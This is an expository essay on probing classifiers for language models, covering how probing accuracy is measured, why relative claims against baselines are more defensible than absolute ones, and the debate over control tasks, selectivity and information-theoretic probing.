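# What probing accuracy shows about a language model, and how to word the result

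## What a probing experiment measures

A probe, or diagnostic classifier, is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of a text from a language model's internal vectors. The property is usually linguistic, such as a word's part of speech or the tense of a sentence's main verb. Researchers began using probes around 2015 because neural networks store what they learn as long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. The usual score is probing accuracy, the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly. When it is high, papers commonly report that the model "encodes" the property. Researchers have argued for years over whether the score supports that claim, and much of the argument depends on how the experiment works.

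### One experiment from start to finish

To probe a language model for part of speech, a researcher starts with a trained model and keeps its weights fixed throughout the experiment. The researcher then takes a text in which every word is labeled with its part of speech and runs each sentence through the model. The model processes the sentence in a series of stages, called layers, and computes a vector for every word at each layer. In "They book a room", the vector for "book" at the sixth layer might be a list of 768 numbers, which the researcher saves with the label "verb". Many models split rarer words into pieces, in which case the researcher averages the pieces' vectors or keeps one of them. The representation of a word or sentence at a given layer is the vector, or set of vectors, that the model computes for it there.

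Several thousand sentences produce a large table of vectors and labels. The researcher trains a classifier on most of the table and sets the rest aside. During training, the classifier adjusts its own weights to match the labels as closely as possible. It then labels the vectors from the held-out sentences, and the percentage it gets right is the probing accuracy. The classifier receives only the vectors, not the words, so a high score looks like evidence about the vectors.

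Belinkov, in *Probing Classifiers*, a review article of 2022, gives each part of this procedure a symbol. The original model *f* maps an input *x* to an output, and *f_l(x)* is the representation of *x* at layer *l*. The probe *g* maps *f_l(x)* to a property *z*. Each of the two has its own data: the original dataset *D_O*, on which somebody trained *f*, and the probing dataset *D_P*, which supplies the labels for *g*. The two tasks can have little to do with each other. In Belinkov's example, *f* judges the sentiment of a text while *g* predicts parts of speech. The result of the experiment is then

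PERF(*g*, *f*, *D_O*, *D_P*),

a performance figure that depends on all four components. A sentence like "layer 6 scores 95% on part of speech" mentions one of them and leaves the reader to guess the rest.

Probing accuracy can depend heavily on the original model and its training data. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, trained the same network architecture on several tasks, then trained a probe to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained. Accuracy was 87.3% when the network was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and 10.3% when it was trained to output parse trees.

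Accuracy also depends on the method used to read the vectors. One study sorted skip-gram word vectors (an early kind, learned by predicting a word's neighbours) into 1,000 clusters and gave each cluster a part of speech. This was right 81.1% or 85.8% of the time, depending on how many neighbours of each word were used in training. In *What's in an Embedding?*, Köhn (2015) later trained a linear classifier on skip-gram vectors and got 94.4% in both conditions. Köhn suggested that clustering had discarded information.

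The choice of probing dataset can affect what a probe learns. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) trained a probe to predict whether a given word occurred in a given sentence. When they drew the "absent" words at random from the whole corpus, the classifier tended to memorize which words were usually present or absent and made little use of the sentence vector. They had to rebuild the data so that every "absent" word also appeared as a "present" word elsewhere. Belinkov writes that the effect of the choice of datasets "has not been widely studied".

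### Linear and multilayer probes

A researcher picks the probe from some probe family, meaning a set of classifiers such as all linear classifiers. A linear probe computes one score per label from the vector *h*:

score(*c*) = *w_c* · *h* + *b_c*,

where *w_c* is a list of weights for label *c* and *b_c* a constant. The label with the highest score wins. With 45 part-of-speech tags and vectors of 768 numbers, that makes about 35,000 adjustable weights.

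Köhn used the geometry of a linear probe to explain exactly what a high score means. If two vectors both get the label "noun", the "noun" score at any point on the straight line between them is a weighted average of the "noun" scores at the two ends, because the scores are linear. The same weights apply to every rival label. The "noun" score is higher than each rival score at both ends, so it is also higher everywhere in between. Each label therefore occupies a single convex region, one without dents or separate islands. If a linear probe does well, the nouns lie mostly in one such region and the verbs in another. Köhn called this "a fairly strong statement about the structure of the vector space", and it is much more definite than what most later authors wrote about their scores.

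A multilayer probe, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), has one or more hidden layers with a nonlinear function between the vector and the scores. Its boundaries can bend, and one label can cover several separate regions. It also has many more weights, increasing from 35,000 to about 814,000 for the part-of-speech probe with a single hidden layer of 1,000 units.

Researchers disagreed early on about whether to use linear or multilayer probes. Conneau and colleagues wanted training sets large enough for multilayer probes, in case a sentence vector held a property in nonlinear form, and they used a multilayer probe for their main results. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) chose a linear model because a diagnostic classifier should "merely read out" what is there and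 not perform complex computations of its own. Both reasons are sensible, but they conflict, because a probe flexible enough to find a property in any form can also do some of the computation itself.

### Word types, occurrences and context

A word type is a word as an item of vocabulary. A token is one occurrence of it in a text, so "the dog saw the cat" has five tokens and four types. (Engineers also use "token" for the word pieces that a language model reads, so "occurrence" is the safer term.)

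Köhn studied uncontextualized vectors, which represent each word type with one fixed vector in every sentence. A probe on such vectors always gives a word the same label. For example, "put" can be present or past tense depending on the sentence, but its vector stays the same. No classifier working from these vectors alone can therefore do better than a table listing each word's most frequent label. Köhn estimated this upper limit, and the better vectors came close to it in all his tasks. A score of 94.4% on part of speech thus shows how well the probe predicts the usual part of speech of words in the vocabulary, but not whether it can tell the noun "book" from the verb.

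A word's contextual vector differs from one occurrence to the next because the model computes it from the surrounding sentence as well as the word itself. Much of the debate over probing concerned two early models that produce such vectors, ELMo and BERT. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released ELMo in 2018. It runs recurrent networks over a sentence in both directions and combines their states into a vector for each word. Google released BERT later that year. It is a transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, and it learned by filling in hidden words in text. Both models are very small by 2026 standards, but the arguments about them carry over to larger models because a probing experiment has the same parts whatever the size of *f*.

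Contextual vectors remove the ceiling, but a probe can still label most occurrences of a word correctly just by recognizing the word from its vector. This works because most occurrences of a word share a part of speech.

### The early studies

Belinkov dates the approach to two 2015 papers, both on uncontextualized word vectors. Köhn's paper covered properties such as case, gender and tense, across seven languages. *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, by Gupta, Boleda and colleagues, used logistic regression to predict facts about countries and cities from the vectors of their names. These facts included latitude, fertility rate and membership of organizations. For yes-or-no facts about countries, the classifier was right 90% of the time, compared with 86% for always guessing the more common answer. Across the paper's tasks, the error fell by around 30%.

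In 2016 researchers began applying the method to networks that read whole sentences. According to Belinkov, Shi, Padhi and Knight classified the hidden states of a machine translation system to find out what it had learned about syntax. Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016), in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, proposed a "diagnostic method" for vectors that represent sentence meaning. Adi and colleagues tested whether sentence vectors revealed a sentence's length, the words it contained and their order. Computer vision researchers had the same idea at about that time. Conneau and colleagues later made the approach into something like a standard benchmark, with ten tasks of 100,000 training sentences each and three kinds of network trained in various ways.

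Hupkes and colleagues, who introduced the term "diagnostic classifier", wanted to know how a small recurrent network computes arithmetic. They trained the network to read expressions such as (5 − (2 + 3)) one symbol at a time and output the answer. It could do this by keeping a running total for the whole expression, adding or subtracting each number as it arrives, or by working out each bracket separately and holding the intermediate results in memory. The two strategies require different numbers at each step, so the researchers trained linear probes to predict both sequences from the network's hidden states. For expressions with nine numbers, the probes' predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running total and at 0.52 with the bracket-by-bracket results. The researchers concluded that the network followed something close to the running-total strategy, though the fit was poor for expressions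 whose brackets nest to the right.

### From score to conclusion

These authors described what a good score showed in different ways. Conneau and colleagues took a successful tense classifier to mean that the network was "storing readable tense information". Ettinger and colleagues wrote of testing for the "extractability" of semantic information. In a 2017 study of machine translation, Belinkov and his co-authors used the classifier's score as a proxy for the "quality" of the representations. Hupkes and colleagues made the strongest claim, that high accuracy indicates that the information is "indeed computed by the network".

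Researchers also treated low accuracy as evidence that information was absent. Hupkes and colleagues took it to suggest that the information "is not represented in the hidden state". Adi and colleagues' basic premise was that if no classifier can be trained to predict a property, the property "is not encoded in the representation". They immediately qualified this with "or rather, not encoded in a useful way".

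One of Conneau and colleagues' results shows why the choice of word matters. They trained a network as an autoencoder, which has to rebuild its input sentence from the vector. When the probe had to name which of 1,000 words the sentence contained, it scored only 17.5% on these vectors. By the rule of Hupkes and colleagues, that suggests the words are not represented. But the network had learned to reproduce the sentence from the same vector, so the vector almost certainly contained information about the words. Conneau and colleagues proposed that it held this information in a complex form, "not easily readable by our MLP". That is probably right, but it means that the low score depends on both the vector and the particular probe, and the same must be true of the high scores.

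A classifier can predict a property from a vector even when it would be odd to say that anything "computed" that property. Adi and colleagues also probed sentence vectors that were plain averages of word vectors. Averaging involves no counting, yet a classifier sorted these averages into eight bands of sentence length with 45% to 65% accuracy, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common band. Replacing every word with a random one lowered the accuracy only slightly. Word vectors scatter roughly around zero, so averaging more of them tends to produce a vector of smaller magnitude, and the classifier can use that magnitude to predict sentence length. Whether the averages "encode" sentence length depends on whether "encode" means anything more than that length can be predicted from them.

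Belinkov observes that terms like quality, readability and usability often appear "without precise definitions". He also doubts that a probing score can support absolute claims about a representation, as opposed to comparisons.

Probing was developed on older models, but researchers still train probes on large language models in 2026, for instance to audit them for sensitive information or to detect hidden backdoors. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses the more modest word "decodable" to explain high accuracy, meaning that some probe can predict the property from the model's internal activity. But the survey's list of appropriate uses for probing still includes establishing that a property "is encoded".

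## Absolute and relative claims

An absolute claim is a statement about one representation taken alone, such as "this layer encodes syntax". A relative claim compares a representation with another representation, or with a stated baseline, under the same probe and the same data. "A linear probe labels parts of speech more accurately from layer 6 than from layer 2" is a relative claim. In Belinkov's notation it has the form

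PERF(*g*, *f*₁, *D_O*, *D_P*) > PERF(*g*, *f*₂, *D_O*, *D_P*),

where *f*₁ and *f*₂ supply the two representations and everything else is the same on both sides. An absolute claim mentions only a single *f*.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) briefly introduced the distinction in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, while reviewing earlier work. They noted that researchers had used probes to make "relative claims between models or components" or "absolute claims about models above baselines". Their use of "absolute" is looser than the definition above, because a claim that a model beats a baseline is a comparison.

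Belinkov later concluded that absolute claims about representation quality "seem difficult to make", whereas better controls and metrics allow relative claims and help to answer questions such as how extractable a property is. His wording leaves room for some absolute claims. He calls them difficult rather than impossible, and the sentence concerns quality, one of the terms he had criticized as undefined. In the same summary he still writes that probing can indicate "which information is encoded" in representations that somebody plans to reuse. Braun (2026) puts the point more strongly in *Excess Separability*, a study of how to detect whether a model has trained on its test questions, citing Belinkov for a consensus that accuracy "means something only relative to a declared control".

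### Is 87.8 a high score?

Belinkov asks whether a performance of 87.8 in an imagined experiment is high or low, which can't be answered without other numbers for comparison. The table shows two invented tasks on which a probe gets the same score.

| Accuracy in % (invented figures) | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common label | 15.0 | 70.0 |
| Probe on an untrained copy of the network | 62.0 | 86.5 |
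| Probe on the trained network | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Best known system working from the text | 91.0 | 97.5 |

On task A, the probe scores 25.8 points higher on the trained network than on one with random weights, and its result is close to the best achieved by any system. On task B, it scores 1.3 points higher, and the best system is almost ten points ahead of it. A researcher who reported only the 87.8 could write "the model encodes the property" in both cases.

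Authors describe scores in very different words when there is no agreed scale. *Universal and Independent* (2022) compares two earlier papers that used the SentLen task, in which the probe predicts sentence length. One reported 69.5% to 96.2% for BERT and described the information as "somehow" represented in the lower layers. The other reported 38% to 51% for recurrent networks and called this "solid performance".

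Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to report each score as a share of the available range:

share = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the accuracy possible from some simple set of inputs, and the ceiling is the accuracy possible from the full input. If the untrained network's accuracy in the table is the floor, the probe's accuracy is 89% of the way from the floor to the ceiling on task A and 12% of the way on task B.

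Garg applied the idea to published probes on large language models, using as the floor the score of a classifier that saw only fragments of the input text. One study trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, and they scored 0.94 to 0.98. The text classifier scored 0.92 to 0.98, because the role-played conversations were full of cues to these attributes. Another study trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. When the training statements compared numbers and the test statements were Spanish–English translations, the probes scored 0.97, while the text classifier scored 0.49, no better than chance. The probes in the two studies scored almost the same, but only the truth probes clearly detected something that could not be predicted from the wording. Garg concludes that the user-attribute scores neither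 establish nor rule out that the model represents these attributes.

### The argument step by step

The case against absolute claims has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A probing score is a joint product of the probe, the representation and the data.
2. A high score can arise even when the representation contributes little.
3. Anyone who makes an absolute claim credits the representation with the result.
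4. The score alone therefore does not support an absolute claim.

A probe's score depends on both the representation and the probe. Hewitt and Liang describe the extreme case, where a representation preserves the whole sentence and a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. In that case, the probe learns the linguistic task itself and uses the representation only to identify the words.

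The evidence that this happens in practice, at least in part, comes mostly from untrained networks, whose weights are still random. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained multilayer probes on several trained recurrent networks and an untrained one. With all the labeled data, the untrained network was only 3 percentage points behind the best trained model on part of speech, and 8 points behind on a harder task with 1,327 tags that describe a word's role in the sentence structure. When they cut the probe's training data to 1%, the untrained network fell below every trained model and even below a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag. They proposed that with plenty of data the probe could identify neighbouring words from the vectors and memorize which tags went with which combinations.

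Linear probes can also do well on an untrained vision network. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached them to a small network for recognizing handwritten digits. Before the network was trained, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% as the images passed through its random layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists probing among several methods that can produce plausible-looking explanations of randomly initialized networks.

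The probe succeeds on an untrained network because the network's vectors carry a good deal of information about the words in the sentence, even though the network has learned nothing about parts of speech. The premise that the representation "contributes little" is therefore true only if contributing means more than passing on the input. Most people who write that a model encodes syntax do mean more than that, namely that training has led the model to organize its vectors by syntactic category. A high score on an untrained network is a good reason to doubt that the probe's accuracy shows this.

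Narrower absolute claims have the same problem. A researcher might narrow "the model encodes the property" to "the model represents the property linearly" because a linear probe succeeded. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) argues that a linear probe can succeed in two different cases. The vectors might have few dimensions and consist largely of the probed factors, or they might hold a rich set of features from which a linear probe can read these factors and many others. The pretrained encoders in its experiments fell between these two cases.

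The absolute claim may still be true, and the score may still be evidence for it. A score supports "the model has learned parts of speech" to the extent that the score would have been unlikely if the model had not learned them. A high score is strong evidence if an untrained network stays at chance, but weak evidence if the untrained network comes within three points, because a high score was then likely either way. To judge how well a score supports the absolute claim, a researcher therefore has to compare it with the untrained network's score.

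### What a comparison cancels

Suppose that the accuracy of a probe on a representation *R* is a simple sum,

accuracy(*R*) = *r*(*R*) + *p*,

where *r*(*R*) is what the representation contributes and *p* is what the probe gains from its own flexibility and the labeled data. Nobody can observe the two parts separately. But if a researcher runs the same probe with the same data on two representations, then

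accuracy(*R*₁) − accuracy(*R*₂) = *r*(*R*₁) − *r*(*R*₂),

and the unknown *p* has disappeared. A difference can thus be informative when neither score is. Some researchers have questioned whether one can separate a representation's knowledge from a probe's learning at all. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the separation on information-theoretic grounds.

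The subtraction works only if *p*, the probe's own gain, is the same for both representations. For example, a probe might be tested on 100 held-out words at two layers (the figures are again invented). Layer A's arrangement of nouns and verbs lets the probe label 70 words correctly, and layer B's lets it label 78. If the probe gets another 12 right on either layer by memorizing individual words, the scores are 82 and 90, and the difference of 8 is the difference between the layers. But if word identity is easier to read from layer A, memorization might add 20 there and only 8 on layer B. The scores would then be 90 and 86, so layer A would look better by 4 points even though its arrangement accounts for 8 fewer correct labels.

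Several studies had found higher part-of-speech accuracy on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second, and Hewitt and Liang's own linear probe scored 97.2% and 96.6%. The usual reading was that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suspected another explanation, which was that the first layer is closer to the input words, so each word might be easier for a probe to recognize there. Their control tasks, which measure how well a probe can memorize random labels for words, gave results consistent with this. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a Stanford NLP Group blog post on the same work, concludes that the result does not confirm the explanation and "merely reopens the question". That seems right, since showing that a probe can use word identity more easily on one layer does not show how much it did so when it labeled parts of speech.

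In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) treat a representation and its probe as a single model and select the best probe for each representation by a statistical criterion that penalizes needless complexity. Different representations did best with different probes in their experiments, and they warn that a single fixed configuration "might be misleading". Their method makes the comparison fairer in one respect, because a fixed probe may suit one representation better than another. But when the probes differ, their effects no longer cancel out, so the result compares two pairs of representation and probe rather than two representations. Either comparison can be useful if the report makes clear which one it is.

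Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's can also mislead when the representation and the baseline contain different parts of the property. Suppose that 90 out of 100 words have their usual part of speech and 10 do not. A baseline that uses only the word itself gets the 90 right. If a representation contains the correct tags for the 10 exceptions and nothing useful about the rest, a probe might get the 10 exceptions right and 30 of the others right by chance. The probe would then score 40, which is 50 points below the baseline, even though the representation contains exactly the information that the baseline lacks.

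Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, deal with this by training one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the representation combined. In the invented example, the combined probe could get all 100 words right, and the gain of 10 would be what the representation adds. They tested the method on ELMo, measuring in bits how much a linear probe's uncertainty about the part of speech fell. Ordinary subtraction of the word-vector baseline gave 0.20 for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, halving the gap between the layers. In RoBERTa, a transformer closely related to BERT, part-of-speech information had seemed to fade in the later layers, but most of what faded was information that the input layer already held.

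Comparisons between models also need to account for the data the original models were trained on. Belinkov points out that researchers usually compare models trained on different datasets. If a probe does better on BERT than on ELMo, the result supports a conclusion about those two trained models, but cannot show whether the transformer architecture or the training text made the difference. Zhang and Bowman avoided this problem by training the same kind of recurrent network on the same quantity and type of text for each task. When language models scored higher than translation models, they could therefore attribute the difference to the training task with much more confidence.

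It is hard to say how often comparisons mislead in practice. According to Belinkov, a few studies found that more complex probes raised the scores but left the ranking of representations much the same, an observation he calls "somewhat anecdotal". He adds that rankings can flip under other measures. Repeating a comparison with many probes is a reasonable precaution. If the probes agree, it is less likely that one probe's peculiarities produced the result, although all of them might still benefit from the same shortcut. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021) presents Probe-Ably, software meant to make such large sets of experiments easier to run.

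### Statements that need no comparison

Some absolute statements are true regardless of how other representations would have scored. "A linear classifier trained on this dataset labels 95% of held-out words correctly from layer 6" is true if the researcher did the experiment properly. The more general statement that *some* linear function predicts part of speech from these vectors with about that accuracy on similar text is then also true, because the trained probe is such a function. Anyone can check this by running the probe on new examples. With 10,000 independent held-out examples, sampling error on a score of 95% is only about half a percentage point.

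A low score doesn't show that the property can't be predicted from the representation. As with Conneau and colleagues' autoencoder, another function from the same family or a larger family might still succeed.

Many authors would defend the stronger absolute claim that a successful probe shows the information is there. In their standards for probing research, Barez and colleagues say that success shows "information presence rather than causal use". *Representation in large language models* (2025) defends a similar view. Probes for truth sometimes fail on negated sentences, which suggests that they picked up another property that usually accompanies truth. The paper argues that even then, a successful probe shows that the representation carries "correlational information" about truth, because the representation carries information about something correlated with truth.

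This is correct, but the original sentence carries at least as much information in this sense as any vector that a network computes from it. Stanford NLP Group's post gives the example of a camera. We can train a network to recognize the objects in a camera's photographs, but nobody says that the camera has "learned" image classification. A good held-out score supports the conclusion "information about the property is present", but the same score would support that conclusion equally well if the model had only copied its input. The conclusion is also quite different from the claim about quality that Belinkov considered difficult to make.

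The post also gives a useful way to write down what a probing experiment can test. The broad hypothesis, that a model has developed a notion of some linguistic property for its own purposes, is hard to test directly. The substitute is that the representation has features that

- predict the property,
- are accessible to a specific family of functions, such as linear ones,
- emerge when somebody trains the probe in a specific way on a specific dataset,
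- generalize to held-out examples, and
- do so better than a baseline representation.

The last condition makes the hypothesis a relative claim. Without it, the hypothesis is one of the absolute claims that remain defensible. Both versions need the conditions about the probe family and the dataset.

### Repairing a claim by naming the baseline

Many claims that look absolute are shorthand for relative ones and need only a longer sentence. Few papers report a probe's accuracy alone. They usually include a baseline, such as a majority guess, static word vectors or an untrained network, so "BERT encodes tense" can often be fairly read as "a probe on BERT predicts tense more accurately than our baseline". If a linear probe predicts tense from BERT with 88% accuracy and always guessing the more common tense gives 50%, the author can report both figures.

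A relative claim is only as interesting as its baseline. If a probe beats a majority guess, the representation contains something relevant to the property, but the identity of the words may be enough. If the probe does better on the trained model than on an untrained network of the same design, training has made the property easier for that probe to predict. This second result is much closer to what people mean when they say that a model has learned something. Readers can't tell from the phrase "encodes tense" which of the two results supports it.

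*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives a good example of a claim stated with its comparison. It reports a probe that uses the activations of a 70-billion-parameter model to predict which prompts lead to a type of response it labels "derail". Balanced accuracy, which weights each class equally, levelled off at 0.83 to 0.87 in the later layers. From layer 16 onward it exceeded the scores from all 200 runs with shuffled labels, which rules out chance. To test whether differences between the prompts could explain the result, the paper also reports an identical probe trained on a 1-billion-parameter model that had never produced the responses. That probe reached 0.72, apparently because the derail prompts were more ambiguous. The paper therefore claims that the large model's score is 14 points above this prompt-only baseline. It acknowledges that the larger model may represent the same prompt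 in more detail, which could also explain the margin.

### Thermometers and craftspeople

Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places in a network at once. A single thermometer reading can support an absolute claim because the scale is fixed in advance and the reading depends on where the thermometer is placed. In their own experiments, however, Alain and Bengio relied on comparisons. They fitted linear probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict the classes that the network itself had learned to predict. The error fell from 99% on the input image to 31% at the last block, with hardly any reversals. They also warned that the measurements would be "entirely meaningless" if the probes overfitted.

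Even in this experiment, the probes were not all the same size. Alain and Bengio averaged each channel of a layer over the image, which gave the probe 256 inputs at the first block and 2,048 at the last. The later probes therefore had about eight times as many weights. Larger probes may explain part of the overall drop in error, but they cannot explain all of it, since the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six blocks with 1,024 channels each.

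Hewitt and Liang preferred to call probes craftspeople, whose performance depends both on their materials and on their own abilities. High probing accuracy does not prove that a representation is good, just as a good chair does not prove that the wood was good. Subtracting one representation's probing score from another's assumes that the probe works equally well with both, like a carpenter who is equally skilled with oak and pine. The analogy leaves out the effect of training data, because a carpenter usually knows the trade before the wood arrives, whereas a probe learns from the representations being tested. Extra training examples can therefore make up for a poorer representation.

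## Whether the probe has learned the task itself

A probe can label a word correctly because it recognizes that word or because it has found something that the vectors of nouns, for example, have in common. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) calls the first memorization and the second generalization. Most words in held-out text also occur in the training text, so the probe can label them correctly either way, and accuracy alone cannot show which it is doing. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how well a probe can memorize.

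### Building a control task

Hewitt and Liang worked with the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of English sentences labeled with 45 part-of-speech tags. Their control task for part of speech takes five steps:

1. List every word type in the corpus.
2. Draw a random tag for each type, using the tags' actual frequencies in the text as probabilities. If 13% of the words in the text are singular nouns, each type has a 13% chance of becoming one.
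3. Relabel the corpus, giving every occurrence of a type the tag drawn for it. "Dog" might now be a preposition in every sentence.
4. Train a new probe of the same design on the same vectors with the new labels, and measure its accuracy on held-out text.
5. Subtract this accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags.

The result is the selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task.

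The language model cannot have learned the new labels during its training, because the researcher made them up afterwards. But each word keeps its label throughout the corpus, so a probe can learn the labels by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. If every occurrence had its own random label, there would be nothing to learn, and every probe would score at chance on held-out text.

A probe that has memorized the label of every word in its training text still has to guess the labels of words that were missing from it. The ceiling on control accuracy is therefore the share of held-out words whose types occurred in training, plus the share that did not occur but are guessed correctly. If 97% of the held-out words occurred in training and guesses are right 13% of the time, the ceiling is 97 + 0.13 × 3, or about 97.4%.

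Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for dependency edges, the links in a sentence between each word and the word it depends on. In "the dog barked", "the" depends on "dog" and "dog" depends on "barked". The probe receives the vectors of the whole sentence and has to pick the word that a given word depends on. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three rules, with equal probability: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. They could not use a random position as a fixed label, because a sentence of eight words has no twelfth word.

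### What Hewitt and Liang found

They ran both tasks on ELMo's first contextual layer, with 39,832 training sentences. The simplest probe was linear for part of speech. For dependency edges it was bilinear, so it scored a pair of words by combining their vectors through a single weight matrix. The default multilayer probes had hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives accuracies in percent and selectivities in percentage points.

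| Probe | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity | Dependency edges | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Default settings** | | | | | | |
| Linear / bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| **With dropout of 0.4** | | | | | | |
| Linear / bilinear | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
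| One hidden layer | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |
| **Tuned for selectivity** | | | | | | |
| Linear / bilinear | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| One hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

(The paper's running text gives 16.7 as the selectivity of the default bilinear probe, but its table shows that this is the figure with dropout.)

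The default linear probe and the probe with one hidden layer differ in accuracy by 0.1 points on part of speech and by 21.6 points on the control task. The linear probe cannot store an arbitrary label for that many words, so much of its 97.2% accuracy on part of speech must come from patterns that many words share. The probe with a hidden layer could have reached most of its score by memorizing. The control task does not show that it did, since a probe that can memorize may still use the shared patterns.

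On dependency edges, the probe with one hidden layer beats the bilinear probe by 3.3 points, but it does slightly better on random attachments than on real ones. Hewitt and Liang thought that a bilinear function might not capture some information about sentence structure, so they did not recommend always using the simplest probe. In such cases, a researcher might choose a multilayer probe and tune it for selectivity.

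Dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step, was the usual way to constrain a probe at the time. With dropout of 0.4, selectivity fell for three of the four multilayer probes. This is probably because dropout is meant to stop a network from learning quirks of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones, but a memorized word label does carry over when the same word appears in the held-out text.

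Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better for part of speech. With one hidden layer, control accuracy fell from 92.8% to 80.6%, while part-of-speech accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. The smaller probe has to compress each vector into ten numbers, which can separate nouns from verbs but leave little room to distinguish thousands of words. Penalizing large weights helped on dependency edges. Training on fewer sentences made the part-of-speech probes more selective but greatly lowered accuracy on dependency edges. Hewitt and Liang write that their tuned probes were considerably more selective than those with dropout in every case, but in their table the bilinear probe's selectivity was 16.7 with dropout and only 7.9 after tuning.

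None of these methods worked over a broad range of settings, so a researcher who wants a selective multilayer probe has to tune the settings to find one. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) presents an alternative measure that, according to the paper, does not need this tuning.

### Is memorization a fault?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probing needs controls but objected to this one on several grounds. One is that it removes ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it has the same label everywhere in the control task. This is a fair criticism of the subtraction, because the two tasks differ in difficulty. A probe that only memorized would do well on the control task but make mistakes on real tags whenever a word had more than one. Control accuracy may therefore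 overstate the accuracy that memorization can reach on the real task. Real tags also follow patterns that make them easier to learn than random ones, which causes an error in the other direction.

Pimentel and colleagues also pointed out that a lookup table solves the control task with no learned parameters at all. It returns the label that a word had in training, or the most common label if the word is new. Its accuracy is

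1 − (share of held-out words not seen in training) × (error rate of always guessing the most common label).

Hewitt and Liang described the same ceiling, and they would probably agree that the ideal solution is pure memorization. But a probe is given vectors rather than words, so unlike a lookup table, it has to work out which word each vector stands for and fit all the labels into its weights. Control accuracy shows how close the probe comes to the lookup table, so the measurement is still informative even though such a table exists.

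Their most interesting objection is that memorization is part of knowing a language. Children have to memorize words, so researchers should not prefer probes that are bad at it. But control tasks test the probe's ability to memorize, not the model's. If a language model has stored the fact that "dog" is a noun, the model knows something about the word, whereas if the probe learned the label "noun" from the researcher's training data, the model has supplied only the word's identity. The objection is still a good reason not to choose probes by selectivity alone. A model might store some property separately for each word, with no pattern that the words share, and a highly selective probe would probably miss it.

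The two groups also disagreed about what a probe's mistakes mean. Hewitt and Liang compared the errors of ten linear probes and ten probes with one hidden layer. The multilayer probes were better at telling nouns from adjectives, but they often labeled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the corpus has a singular one. The linear probes made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang hypothesized that the multilayer probes had detected "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combined them into a distinction that the representation itself did not make. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the multilayer probes were more accurate overall, so the simpler probes would mislead a researcher more often. They are right if the aim is to find out what can be predicted from the vectors, but a probe that builds new distinctions is a problem for a researcher who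 wants to know how the model has organized them.

These disputes stem from a disagreement about the purpose of probing. Pimentel and colleagues define it as estimating how much information a representation contains about a property. Under that definition, the most accurate probe is always the best one, and the choice between saying that the representation encodes the structure and saying that the probe has learned the task is a "false dichotomy".

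Zhu and Rudzicz defended the dichotomy by splitting a probe's loss into parts:

loss = H(*T*) − I(*T*; *R*) + KL.

The loss is the cross-entropy, which is low when the probe gives high probability to the correct tags. H(*T*) is the uncertainty about the tag *T* before seeing the representation *R*. I(*T*; *R*) is the mutual information, or how much knowing *R* reduces that uncertainty. KL measures how far the probe's predicted probabilities are from the best possible predictions from *R*. A low loss can come from a representation that contains a lot of information about the tag, or from a probe that has learned to make good use of the information available. Both can be true at once, and Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their criticism assumes an exclusive "or".

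Zhu and Rudzicz then applied the same formula to the control task and took the difference between the two results. This difference equals the mutual information plus an error term that depends on how far each probe falls short of its own optimum. Pimentel and colleagues had proposed a criterion that randomizes the representation instead of the labels. Its error term has almost the same form, so in theory the two criteria measure nearly the same thing.

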